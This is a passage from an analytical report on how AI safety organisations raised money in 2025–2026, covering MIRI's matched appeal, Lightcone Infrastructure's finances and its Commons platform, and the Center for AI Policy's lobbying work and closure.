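However, none of this shows how much MIRI gained from having a matching pledge instead of an ordinary grant. The SFF worker personally guessed that without a request for matching, SFF would have given MIRI "less, but not a lot less". If SFF would have given $1.4 million outright, MIRI gained about $200,000 by accepting the condition, but took a considerable risk. Had direct gifts stopped at $368,000, MIRI would have received $368,000 from SFF instead of $1.4 million.

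The donors were therefore right that their gifts could bring in more money that December, even though SFF might have given MIRI most of that money unconditionally if it had never offered a match. The worker expected the difference to be larger in later rounds, since SFF wants to reward applicants for seeking other donors.

The match may also have persuaded people to give more, but the size of any increase is unknown because MIRI had no similar campaign without a match. Some donors may have moved gifts to MIRI from other AI safety groups, and those gifts would not have increased the total that small donors gave to the field.

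There is better evidence that the small donors weren't paying for something the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would otherwise have funded. SFF simulated how its evaluators would spend a larger budget. With another $5 million for all applicants, they would have given MIRI only $30,000 more, and with another $15 million, $160,000 more, so SFF was unlikely to replace $1.8 million of missing gifts.

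### The gifts from two large donors

In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser's goal. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the December money, this made $16.3 million:

| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| About 350 individual donors | $1,802,437 | 11% |
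| Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | $1,607,000 | 10% |

The 350 donors' gifts would cover less than three months of MIRI's planned spending for 2026. MIRI had expected to spend much of that year raising money, but it said it had roughly tripled its reserves and could hire with much more confidence. That summer it started AI StopWatch, a news channel with daily commentary. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the channel would also cover subjects such as jobs and privacy, in the hope of reaching people who had not thought about extinction.

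The small donors' support was worth far more than 11 percent of the total if it persuaded the large donors to give. Otherwise, the small donors added only their own money and perhaps some of the match.

The fundraiser clearly influenced the anonymous gift. By the January count, MIRI was about $2.8 million short of its target, and the donor offered slightly more than that. But the donor seems to have been attracted by a public target that MIRI had missed. If small donors had given another $500,000, the anonymous donor might have given $500,000 less, in which case the small donations would have displaced part of the larger gift and left MIRI with the same total.

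There was probably a limit to the gap the anonymous donor would have filled. Without one, the December gifts and the match would have added nothing to MIRI's total and saved the donor about $3.4 million. Had direct gifts stopped at $368,000, the gap would have been about $5.3 million, and such a weak response might have put the donor off. The SFF worker thought that public indifference to MIRI would make SFF less enthusiastic about funding it in future, so at least one large funder might pay attention to how many other people are willing to give.

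Moskovitz's gift is harder to explain, because it was larger than the whole target and MIRI's announcement did not give his reasons. His earlier comments on the Effective Altruism Forum suggest that other donors mattered to him, since he hoped to see everything funded "by a more diverse group of actors" who would share the financial and other burdens. MIRI could show him hundreds of other donors, as well as Tallinn.

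Moskovitz had also been critical of the rationalists, the community around LessWrong long associated with MIRI. He wrote that he could not control the norms that effective altruists chose, but could control whether he fuelled them. A gift to MIRI was therefore far from certain. He may have changed his mind, but the book or the rapid progress of AI could have caused that as easily as the fundraiser.

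Other evidence also suggests that he might have given anyway. MIRI had gone six years without a fundraiser, so it did not need a public campaign to attract large gifts. MIRI's *Top Contributors* counts 4,872 contributors over its history, but $15.9 million came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and $5.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Through Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz had indirectly been one of MIRI's main supporters for years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* describes one such grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

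The MIRI employee who answered critics on the forum also mentioned "allies out there who are willing to fund specific projects if we fall short". This somewhat supports the guess that MIRI had other funders to turn to, though the employee was describing its finances in general and named nobody. Moskovitz also joined Tallinn in funding SFF's main round in 2026, which suggests that his giving changed more broadly, for reasons that had little to do with MIRI's 350 donors.

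The fundraiser probably brought in the anonymous gift, mostly by advertising how much MIRI still needed. Moskovitz would probably have given a large sum without the fundraiser, though the other donors may have made his decision easier.

SFF hoped to make its grantees more independent, but one man supplied most of the money. However, MIRI received his gift as a lump sum, and its reserves could now cover about three years of spending at the planned rate. It won't need Moskovitz's goodwill, or many more small donors, until that money begins to run out.

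## Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraisers

Moskovitz supplied most of the money that MIRI received around its 2025 fundraiser. Lightcone Infrastructure, which also appealed to the public that December, has had to operate without his foundation's money. Lightcone is a charity in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong and a related site, the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish work on AI safety. It also owns Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that it rents out for conferences and training programmes. Its staff also build websites for other groups, including the one for AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that attracted millions of readers.

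### Coefficient's staff and their funders

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) used to support Lightcone. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* (2023) describes two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else. Open Philanthropy was therefore already withdrawing funding from part of Lightcone's work before Good Ventures narrowed its giving in 2024.

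According to Lightcone Infrastructure, the Coefficient staff who evaluated it think it is probably still highly cost-effective, but they can't recommend grants to it because of their funders' political and reputational constraints. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had worked on several of the earlier grants, publicly confirmed some of this during the previous year's appeal. He thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had done a lot to bring people and knowledge into AI safety, and that donors who shared Lightcone's goals could reasonably count it among their best options. But he said Good Ventures left the area before his organisation had decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. He had no strong view on Lighthaven.

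Moskovitz's objection to fuelling norms he can't control is more general, and he could hold it and still agree with Rose about LessWrong. If a scandal at one grantee would make his other grants less effective, refusing a good project that carries that risk may be sensible. But the refusal hurts Lightcone badly, because few institutions can replace him as a funder.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) supports Lightcone, but about half of its evaluators have typically had to recuse themselves from decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. The EA Infrastructure Fund, a pooled fund for effective altruism's own organisations, gave Lightcone a grant in 2025, but Habryka expected the fund's new leaders to be more wary of being associated with Lightcone. Government programmes pay for research but not for the websites and buildings that researchers use.

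### What Lightcone needs

Lighthaven almost pays for itself, while LessWrong earns very little. In 2025 donors had to cover $3.1 million:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1M in mortgage interest | $3.6M |
| Lighthaven's income | −$3.2M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7M |
| Mortgage interest postponed from 2024 | $1.0M |
| Net cost to donors | $3.1M |

With no postponed interest to pay, Lightcone needed about $2 million to do the same work in 2026. When it launched its appeal it had less than a month's spending in the bank. Habryka explained what different totals would mean:

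- Below $1.4 million, Lightcone would probably close, sell Lighthaven and find a home for LessWrong's archive.
- With $1.4 million it could survive by mortgaging a property it owns next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and $30,000 to $50,000 in lost income.
- With $2 million it could carry on as before, take on another major project and hire one or two people.
- It was aiming for $3 million, which would give it a reserve.

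Lighthaven's income was also at risk. MATS, an AI safety training programme that had paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, was moving its summer programme elsewhere. Habryka still expected income to rise slightly, because most other clients pay more per day.

### Two campaigns

The previous campaign, over the winter of 2024–25, also had a target of $3 million, because Lightcone then owed two years' interest. It raised just over $2 million from about 600 donors, an average of roughly $3,300. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 covered the postponed interest, which Lightcone might otherwise have had to borrow to pay.

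Lightcone launched its next appeal on December 13, 2025, according to LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* page. Scott Alexander publicised it on his blog in *Open Thread 413*. SFF promised to add 12.5 percent to the first $2.6 million in gifts, for a maximum match of $325,000.

Lightcone had asked SFF for a 25 percent match on donations, but it receives only half of what SFF recommends. Tallinn had helped provide $1.7 million for Lightcone's settlement with the bankrupt estate of FTX, partly as an advance on his future gifts. He expects to hold back half of each recommended grant until he has withheld $1.29 million. A $1,000 gift to the appeal therefore brought in $125 from SFF and reduced the remaining advance by another $125.

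In June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's donation page, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed a total of $1,457,155. By late August, Lightcone had raised only $1,200 more there, bringing the total to $1,458,355 from 69 supporters.

This total may or may not include SFF's match, which the progress bar on LessWrong did include. If it does, donors gave about $1,296,000 and SFF about $162,000. If it doesn't, SFF's share would be about $182,000 and the total about $1.64 million. Either way, Lightcone passed the $1.4 million it needed to survive. It fell short of $2 million unless it received several hundred thousand dollars elsewhere, which is possible because it offered to arrange large gifts directly.

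The 69 supporters gave about $21,000 on average, more than six times the previous year's average. Small donors may not have disappeared, since the earlier campaign's count of 600 donors may include people who gave by other routes. But Lightcone clearly relies on fairly large gifts. One couple reported giving $100,000, about twice their previous gift, and other readers reported gifts of $25,000, $6,000, $2,500 and $1,000. Someone who had given $100,000 the year before, equal to 5 percent of the $2 million Lightcone needed, decided to give nothing.

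One reader thought the appeal's title, "Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone", suggested that Lightcone wasn't interested in $20 gifts. Habryka said the title was mostly a joke, but admitted that Lightcone depends more on substantial private donations than on very small ones. Lightcone's rewards also favour larger donors: a T-shirt for more than $1,000, a plaque on campus for more than $2,000, and a room or other structure named after anyone who gives more than $20,000.

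Small donors outside the United States also had trouble getting tax relief. A British donor could get it through an intermediary charity, but the charity's minimum fee was $250, a quarter of a $1,000 gift. Some readers got around this by swapping donations. A Lightcone supporter in Germany offered to give $3,000 to a charity that was tax-deductible there if someone else gave $3,000 to Lightcone, and another reader accepted.

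### Reasons for giving

Many donors said they were repaying Lightcone for something they had used. In the previous campaign, one donor gave $3,000, reasoning that LessWrong would be reasonably well funded if all its users followed the same policy. Habryka had estimated that the site had between 3,000 and 30,000 active users, as commercial websites count them. Each would have to give between $67 and $667 to raise $2 million. The number of people who gave that year was 600, equivalent to 2 to 20 percent of those users, so each donor had to give much more than an equal share.

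Advertising could not replace these gifts. LessWrong's approximately 20 million page views a year would have earned roughly $40,000 at $2 per thousand views, while the site cost more than $1 million to run.

People can feel they owe LessWrong money without thinking that a donation is the best use of their charitable budget. The donor who gave $3,000 thought that once Lightcone had enough to avoid major cuts, further money would probably do more good elsewhere. Another reader credited Lighthaven with a successful research paper but was anxious about savings. This reader also felt that giving to a place with so many good parties was more like consumption than charity. Habryka advised this reader to give a symbolic amount and become financially secure first.

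The case for Lightcone's effectiveness rests partly on two surveys by Open Philanthropy, of about 200 people in 2020 and 350 in 2023. It chose people whose work it considered especially promising and asked what had helped them start or improve their work on catastrophic risks. From the first survey, it estimated that LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Only SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, cost less, at $9.

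Rose considered the method broadly sensible but rough. It was likely to miss any harm that LessWrong had done, because the survey would not include people the site had discouraged from this kind of work. The results also measure average past value, but donors need to know the effect of additional money. Users write most of LessWrong's content for free, so extra money may add little. Rose guessed that the value of further funding fell three to ten times as steeply as for many other grantees, though he called this a "very made-up number".

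The strongest reason to give to Lightcone is that few institutions will fund it. Coefficient already gives it nothing, so it can't offset a $1,000 donation by giving $1,000 less. One donor called Lightcone the "most inexplicably badly-funded important charity". This argument is good for the first $1.4 million, without which Lightcone would probably have closed, but weaker after that. It also isn't a reason to think Lightcone is better than other neglected organisations.

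One evaluator illustrated this last point with invented numbers. In the example, there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each worth one unit, and Lightcone makes all of them 20 percent better. Supporting Lightcone is then worth two units, twice as much as supporting a typical project. But if good policy work is worth five units, a donor who can identify it should fund it directly.

### Complaints about the spending

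Some readers thought LessWrong could run on a tenth of its budget or less. An earlier budget on Manifund allotted $1.3 million to LessWrong's core staff and $100,000 to hosting and software, so any large saving would have to come from staff. Habryka replied that no ready-made forum software does what LessWrong does, and that keeping a forum alive is hard when it competes with social media. Moderators also had much more work in 2025, because submissions had more than tripled and many were AI-generated text that broke the site's rules.

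LessWrong's history partly supports him. By 2016, after years of poor maintenance and little moderation, activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. It grew several-fold after Habryka's team rebuilt the site. This is good evidence that a neglected forum can decline, but it doesn't show that LessWrong needs its current number of staff.

During the previous campaign, a reader suggested halving salaries, which totaled about $1.4 million for six people. That would have saved about $700,000, more than the difference between Lightcone's survival budget and its normal one. Lightcone aims to pay about 70 percent of what its employees could earn in industry, and its salaries had since drifted below that. Halving salaries would reduce pay to about 35 percent of industry levels, and some employees would probably leave.

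Lighthaven costs donors less than one might expect from its mortgage. Clients covered all but about $400,000 of its 2025 costs, which included roughly $300,000 of property tax that Lightcone hoped to recover. To estimate the campus's value to its clients, Habryka asked regular clients for the highest price they would pay, then charged them halfway between that price and Lightcone's extra cost of hosting them. On average, the highest price was twice the extra cost. At that ratio, an event that costs $100,000 to host is worth $200,000 to the organiser and is priced at $150,000, so it is worth a third more than Lightcone charges.

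He applied that ratio to the $3.1 million of event income he projected for 2025 and got a value of about $4.1 million, more than the campus cost to run. That value benefits the world only if the clients do useful work. The estimate also assumes that all clients value Lighthaven as much as the ones he asked. Some clients may have named a low figure to get a better price, in which case Lighthaven is worth more than he estimated.

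Some donors wanted to support LessWrong without Lighthaven, and at least one wanted the reverse, but earmarking a gift may not achieve this. If Lightcone plans to spend $1.5 million on LessWrong and receives $500,000 earmarked for it, Lightcone can move $500,000 of its other money to Lighthaven. Habryka acknowledged this and said earmarked gifts would change his decisions only if they exceeded what he already planned to spend on the project.

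The donor who stopped giving $100,000 still valued LessWrong but had little enthusiasm for Lightcone's newer projects. One was a website for *Deciding to Win*, a report on how the Democratic Party could win more elections. Its authors asked Lightcone to state that they did not endorse Lightcone's other work. The donor would have preferred Lightcone's staff to hand over the campus, run LessWrong with one or two people and do their own research.

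### Trust in Habryka

The value of a gift to Lightcone depends largely on Habryka's judgement. He decides which projects to take on, and has said he doesn't expect to be willing to run LessWrong on a much smaller budget in the long run. Lightcone's own appeal quoted Mikhail Samin's case against donating. Samin argues that Habryka puts personal conflicts above shared goals and uses the organisation's resources in ways its donors would not endorse.

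Samin's main example is an event at Lighthaven where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin says some donors regretted their gifts when they learned that Lightcone might rent the campus to AI companies. In 2024 Habryka wrote that he would rent to them at "a fair price (and maybe somewhat more as a tax)". In the 2025 discussion he said that a team working to make OpenAI's models more capable would pay a much higher premium, while Google DeepMind's alignment team would probably get a discount. Samin thought the policy had changed, but Habryka said it had not and that Samin kept misrepresenting it.

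Habryka defended Altman's appearance by saying that an outside group had invited him, and that a place for serious discussion should not ban people its owner disagrees with. This is a reasonable policy for a conference centre, and many donors probably support it, but it gives Lightcone's supporters, including any large funder worried about its reputation, little control over who speaks there. Samin was also right to ask for a clearer statement, because "somewhat more" would not have led a donor to expect a very large premium.

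Samin also says that he told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could cooperate, and immediately afterwards asked him to use the information only for that purpose. By Samin's account, Habryka replied a week later that he had already told some people, and was free to do so because he hadn't agreed to any conditions beforehand. Samin did not name the group or describe the plans, so outsiders can't judge how serious this was. It might reasonably make someone careful about confiding in Habryka, but it is weak evidence about how well he spends donations.

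Other people who know Lightcone trust it more. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, gave $10,000 with his wife in the previous campaign and praised Lightcone's honesty. His main worry was that politicians might take AI risks less seriously if they associated those risks with LessWrong's "nerdy weirdos" instead of eminent professors.

Small donors have no formal say in this. They can question Habryka in public, and he answered many of them at length, but their only real leverage is that they can stop giving. The same is true of Lightcone's large donors, though losing one of them hurts Lightcone more.

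### Lightcone Commons

In the summer of 2026, *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announced Lightcone's platform for helping other funders give money away. It is similar to the software behind SFF's S-process, which Lightcone had helped build. Funders can rank projects, evaluators or both, and those who want the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has a budget of $10 million and would give a project up to $100,000, and another has $5 million and would give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so they give about $67,000 and $83,000 respectively.

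Nobody can veto a grant that another funder wants to make, which should help applicants whom one large funder avoids but another likes. Recipients may be charities, companies, individuals or 501(c)(4) organisations, though each funder can restrict what its own money supports.

Habryka expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, and listed these tentative commitments:

| Funder | First round |
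|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | about $5M |
| Two anonymous donors | at least $5M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund (run by Lightcone) | about $2M |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | about $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | about $100,000 |

Telleen-Lawton won the first donor lottery. On these rough figures, Moskovitz's money mattered beyond its size, because without it the others would have offered about $9.3 million and might have missed Tallinn's condition.

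Lightcone charges funders a 3 percent fee, with discounts for large donors. At the full rate, Moskovitz would pay it $150,000 on $5 million. He is therefore willing to pay Lightcone for a service even though his foundation won't give it grants, perhaps because he still decides where his money goes. Four $20 million rounds a year would bring in up to $2.4 million in fees, more than Lightcone now needs from donors, but some of that would have to cover the cost of running the platform.

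Evaluators receive another 2 percent of the money they direct. This pays them for work that takes at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what funders already like. Habryka selects most of the evaluators and is one himself. Zvi Mowshowitz, another of the first evaluators, worried that the platform could make it harder for him and his colleagues to think clearly and honestly, but he had become less worried because this had not happened to him at SFF.

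People with a few thousand dollars can't join directly, since Habryka wants participants who are reasonably likely to distribute at least $50,000 in a round. They can take part only through a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants or the evaluators.

The first round's recommendations were due by October 23, 2026, and the second round's by about January 23, 2027.

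## Advocacy groups that appealed to individuals: the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI

Lightcone got through its 2025 appeal with gifts from 69 supporters, and many donors felt they were repaying it for something they had used. A lobbying group has no such following, because congressional staff use its work but don't pay for it. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a professional lobbying group in Washington, appealed to individuals in May 2025 after most institutions had turned it down, and closed soon afterwards. PauseAI, a largely volunteer movement that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has also had trouble raising money, but it outlasted CAIP.

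### CAIP's work in Congress

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In its launch announcement, it named Thomas Larsen as chief executive, and Lightspeed Grants and some private donors as its first funders. It told policymakers openly that it was worried about human extinction. As a 501(c)(4) organisation, it could lobby without limit.

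Its legislative director, Jason Green-Lowe, later became executive director. Green-Lowe argued that Congress was the right target because a new president can cancel an executive order and federal law can override state law, while Congress very rarely repeals its own laws. In April 2024 CAIP published a model bill with four main parts:

- Developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to undergo private audits, and a small government office could block a system's release if the audit was inadequate.
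- The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
- Groups of people who suffered at least $1 billion of damage in an AI disaster could sue for compensation.
- The government could act immediately against an AI system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control.

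The bill did not call for a pause. Congressional staff tended to stare blankly and end the meeting when CAIP raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, but they invited it back to meet more senior colleagues when it talked about audits.

In just under two years, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff while averaging about six full-time employees. It also ran 20 events, including eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers. In February 2025 it brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI tools that could design new viruses or fake a person's voice.

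It is much harder to say what this achieved. Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, but none of those bills passed, in a Congress that passed very little. Green-Lowe would not name the offices because that would have seriously breached Washington etiquette, so donors could not check with them. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills and was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to help laboratories that sell synthetic DNA check who their customers are.

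Green-Lowe later suggested that funders could have saved $2 million by telling CAIP at the start that they did not want its work. Divided among about four hundred meetings, that is nearly $5,000 per meeting if CAIP did nothing else. This average is a poor measure of whether the money was well spent, because a meeting's effect could range from nothing to changing an important law.

CAIP did not expect its model bill to pass soon. Green-Lowe thought Congress would act only after a mass movement formed or an AI disaster frightened it, and he wanted a finished bill and trusted contacts ready by then. In his view, advocates had wasted the alarm about AI in spring 2023 because they had neither. CAIP's value therefore depended on still being open when Congress was ready to act, so a gift that paid for two more months was worth little unless somebody else paid for the months after that.

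### The appeal of May 2025

When Green-Lowe appealed to the public, CAIP had about $150,000 in reserve and was spending $133,000 a month. It needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its team of ten, and would have to lay everyone off at the end of May if no more money came in.

Small donors had given the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) little until then. The Manifund proposal *Support CAIP's 3-month project on reducing chem-bio AI risk* listed CAIP's income over the previous twelve months as $288,000 from SFF, $250,000 from one private donor and $7,000 in smaller individual gifts, enough to keep CAIP open for about a day and a half.

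CAIP had not tried very hard to find small donors. Green-Lowe later wrote that he had not considered the public a promising source of large sums, and had turned to it "only as a last resort". This was understandable, because in 2024 several donors had written six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Raising a year's salary for a new employee therefore took about one hour of work, while finding and recruiting the employee took eighty.

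CAIP ran one earlier campaign on Manifund, to fund its advocacy in 2025. With eleven days left, it reported that it was $20,000 short of its minimum. Small gifts came to only $7,000 over the year, so the campaign probably either failed or reached its minimum with help from a large donor.

CAIP's newsletter reached about 1,400 subscribers, roughly a hundred of them congressional staff. To cover the budget, every subscriber would have had to give more than $1,100 a year. When one donor complained that CAIP should have posted its results on effective altruist forums much earlier, Green-Lowe conceded that this might be right.

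Cutting costs would not have helped much. Salaries and health insurance made up more than 90 percent of spending, and Green-Lowe said pay was already well below market rates. When CAIP offered lower pay in 2024, the candidates had "serious and obvious problems". It had only two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, so dismissing one would have left important offices without regular visits.

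Donors could give up to $10,000 through CAIP's website or support the Manifund project, which aimed to warn Congress about AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons. The project's goal was $400,000 for three months, which equaled CAIP's entire running costs for that period, and most of the money would have paid existing staff. The project's $50,000 minimum would have covered about eleven days of those costs.

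This gap between the minimum and what CAIP needed made it hard for donors to cooperate. One reader was unwilling to donate alone, because CAIP might close anyway, but would have joined an agreement that took people's money only if a certain total was reached. Green-Lowe pointed to the Manifund page and offered to run a similar campaign with a higher minimum if several people wanted one. Another reader had the same worry but gave $10,000 after thinking about it overnight. He thought there was a small chance that his gift would give CAIP just enough time to recover and so make all of its later work possible.

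He could have given more from his donor-advised fund, but only through a charity such as Manifund. Manifund was willing to pass on at least $50,000 if the project raised that much, but it could send only a limited amount to 501(c)(4) organisations each year and was not sure it could pass on $400,000. Even a popular appeal might therefore have exceeded that limit.

The appeal did not attract enough support. In the series of posts that followed, Green-Lowe announced that he could no longer pay any staff and that CAIP had ceased operations. He kept the corporation and the website, and offered to return if money became available. He does not say in his account of the closure how much the appeal raised, but the total clearly fell far short of $1.6 million.

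CAIP would have needed about 310 donors to fund one year if they had given as much on average as MIRI's did that December. MIRI found 350, but it had a two-decade history, a bestselling book and a $1.6 million matching pledge. CAIP had about thirty days to raise the money, and the public had little idea what it had done. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that individuals won't pay for lobbying, and better evidence that a group can't find several hundred donors in a month after two years of talking mainly to Congress.

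### Why institutions turned CAIP down

Tristan Williams, a research associate at CAIP, later gave three explanations for its closure: its own mistakes, funders setting too high a bar for advocacy, and a bias in the field towards research. His account influenced *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum.

CAIP made serious mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. It then had to reorganise, and some staff were still in the wrong roles afterwards. Colleagues disagreed about how to pursue its mission, and two of the founding team left early. When Williams began writing, he believed that funders simply opposed advocacy. People who knew the funders persuaded him that CAIP's own failings mattered more than he had thought, though none of them told him that CAIP had done more harm than good.

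Larsen was among those who left, in spring 2024. Some readers suspected that funders had trusted him personally and lost interest when he went. Green-Lowe agreed that funders had given far too much weight to Larsen's departure, which he attributed mostly to private reasons. But he had earlier said that Larsen found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed before superintelligence arrived. A founder's reaching that conclusion in less than a year is relevant evidence for donors assessing the organisation.

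CAIP had unsuccessfully asked eight funders for money, including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund. One reader thought this was a strong reason for individuals not to donate either. Funders often have private information about applicants and little incentive to publish criticism. If they all decline, a group that then appeals to the public may deserve to close.

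This argument is stronger if the funders decided independently. Suppose a donor starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that CAIP is worth funding, and that a typical funder turns down good lobbying groups 60 percent of the time, because it dislikes politics, and bad ones 90 percent of the time. If eight funders decide independently and all refuse, the chance that CAIP is worth funding falls to about 4 percent. If seven of them copied the eighth, it falls only to 40 percent.

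At least some funders relied on other people's judgments. Some told Green-Lowe they had heard that CAIP was not a valuable opportunity, and one SFF evaluator had mostly deferred to people in Washington. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view, but another had worked at CAIP until February 2024 and was unimpressed by its results. Small donors couldn't tell how much weight the refusals deserved, because nobody would publicly explain what was wrong.

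Green-Lowe published several of the private replies. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and found its lobbying record better than expected but still too weak. It also said it had an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) organisations, because money for them was scarce and the subject was sensitive. Longview thought CAIP was doing good work but had found more promising opportunities in AI policy, and Macroscopic gave no reason.

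Open Philanthropy's letter supports Williams's first two explanations. Open Philanthropy also wrote that several advocacy groups were doing great work and that there were too few donors to fund them all. This is a good reason for individuals to support advocacy, though not necessarily CAIP. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund lobbying when it trusted the lobbyists. It had recommended large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on a wider range of AI issues than CAIP and has a larger team of experienced policy staff.

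### The case for a higher bar

Funders have reason to be stricter with advocacy than with research. Bad research usually wastes only the money spent on it, but bad advocacy can turn one political party against AI safety or help pass a flawed law that lasts for decades. Congress fully repeals less than one law per two-year term on average. Williams accepts that these risks justify a higher bar for advocacy, but thinks the present one is too high. He argues that AI will become a partisan subject anyway, and that careful advocates might make that less likely. CAIP tried to limit the partisan risk by working with both parties, and Williams suggests that a bill could include an expiry date in case it proves flawed.

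The other worry is that weak groups use up attention that better ones need. Williams replies that a good meeting makes a staffer more interested, which creates openings for other groups. For example, Representative Bill Foster attended more AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstrations. But Green-Lowe himself estimated that the average staffer has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. One half-hour meeting could use all of that time, and if it goes badly, the next group may not get a meeting.

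Funders also struggle to compare a group that promotes an ambitious law with one that promotes a modest law. One grant manager suggested counting "micro-dooms", each of which is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If a strong law would reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and CAIP raised its chance of passing by a hundredth of a point, then CAIP averted one micro-doom. A group would do as much good by adding one percentage point to the chances of a weak law that would reduce the risk by a hundredth of a point. But if CAIP raised the strong law's chances by only a thousandth of a point, it did a tenth as much good, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

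CAIP wrote a 15-page estimate of the micro-dooms it had averted and sent it to a prospective donor. The grant manager had meanwhile given up on such calculations and thought funders mostly had to rely on judgement.

### The alleged bias towards research

Green-Lowe's series *An Activist View of AI Governance* contains the fullest version of Williams's third explanation. Green-Lowe estimates that the United States has three researchers for every advocate working on AI governance, and thinks the ratio should be reversed. He says that many good policy ideas never become draft laws, and that no group promotes them to legislators. He wrote in a comment that the 200th person to study the risks of AI adds little if only 60 advocates can use the results.

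He traces the imbalance to the funders' staff. By his count, they employ four people with academic research backgrounds for each one with political experience. He found nobody on the AI safety grantmaking staff of the five largest institutions who had been a grantmaker outside effective altruism. He believes that researchers feel more comfortable funding other researchers, and that informal decisions leave this preference unchecked. To correct this, he wants funders to publish scoring rules like those he once used for homelessness grants, where a programme earned up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He sent the five funders a draft of this criticism before publishing it. Several corrected details, but in his view none refuted the main point.

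Written criteria would have helped CAIP understand what funders wanted, though not necessarily win grants. Apartments are easy to count, but one grantmaker pointed out that a lobbying group can increase its number of meetings by seeing junior staff who have no influence. Green-Lowe's answer was to score the quality of the meetings too. Someone would still have to judge that quality, probably by asking the same people in Washington whose opinions had already hurt CAIP.

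There may also be too few good advocates to use much more money well. Most people lobbying on AI safety have at least ten years' experience, and Williams knew of no fellowship that trains people for this work, but more than ten for research. CAIP's own trouble hiring suggests the shortage is real. But past funding decisions partly caused it, and Open Philanthropy seemed willing to consider proposals for a training programme.

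### How much money reaches advocacy

Williams claims that less than 3 percent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, a figure that others have repeated. He looked through the main funders' published grants and estimated, without totalling them, that less than 2 percent of the money went to direct advocacy of the kind that 501(c)(4) organisations do. After allowing for unpublished grants and individual gifts, he was 90 percent confident that the true share was between 1 and 15 percent. Someone familiar with the field thought it was between 1 and 10 percent, with a best guess of 2.5 percent.

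He put all spending on AI safety at between $400 million and $2 billion a year, most likely about $800 million. A 2.5 percent share of $800 million would give advocacy $20 million. Combining the lowest figures gives $4 million, and combining the highest gives $300 million, 75 times as much. The claim of "less than 3 percent" is therefore a very uncertain best guess.

The method probably also understates advocacy's share. Some funders say they might not publish political grants, so the public lists leave out more advocacy than research. The narrow definition excludes most campaigns to change public opinion, including MIRI's. Adding MIRI's planned 2026 spending of about $8 million would raise the $20 million to $28 million, or 3.5 percent of the total.

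The share varies a lot between funders. SFF supported CAIP, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund's $772,000 alone was 2.2 percent of SFF's 2025 recommendations. Williams found no grants to 501(c)(4) organisations from the Long-Term Future Fund, and Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, excludes such organisations from its AI recommendations.

Direct advocacy almost certainly gets a small share of the money, even if the true figure is several times higher than his. This does not prove that advocacy deserves more, since lobbying may need fewer people than research. The scarcity that Open Philanthropy described in its letter to CAIP is more useful evidence, because Open Philanthropy had compared the applicants and had no reason to exaggerate their merits while rejecting one of them.

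### PauseAI's three organisations

PauseAI campaigns for a moratorium, which CAIP thought Congress would not discuss. Green-Lowe guessed that a moratorium would become politically possible only after months of protests on the scale of those against the Vietnam War, or with a smaller movement if Britain, the European Union and China had credibly agreed to join. PauseAI is trying to build such a movement. PauseAI consists of several organisations with separate finances, so the income of one is a poor guide to that of the others.

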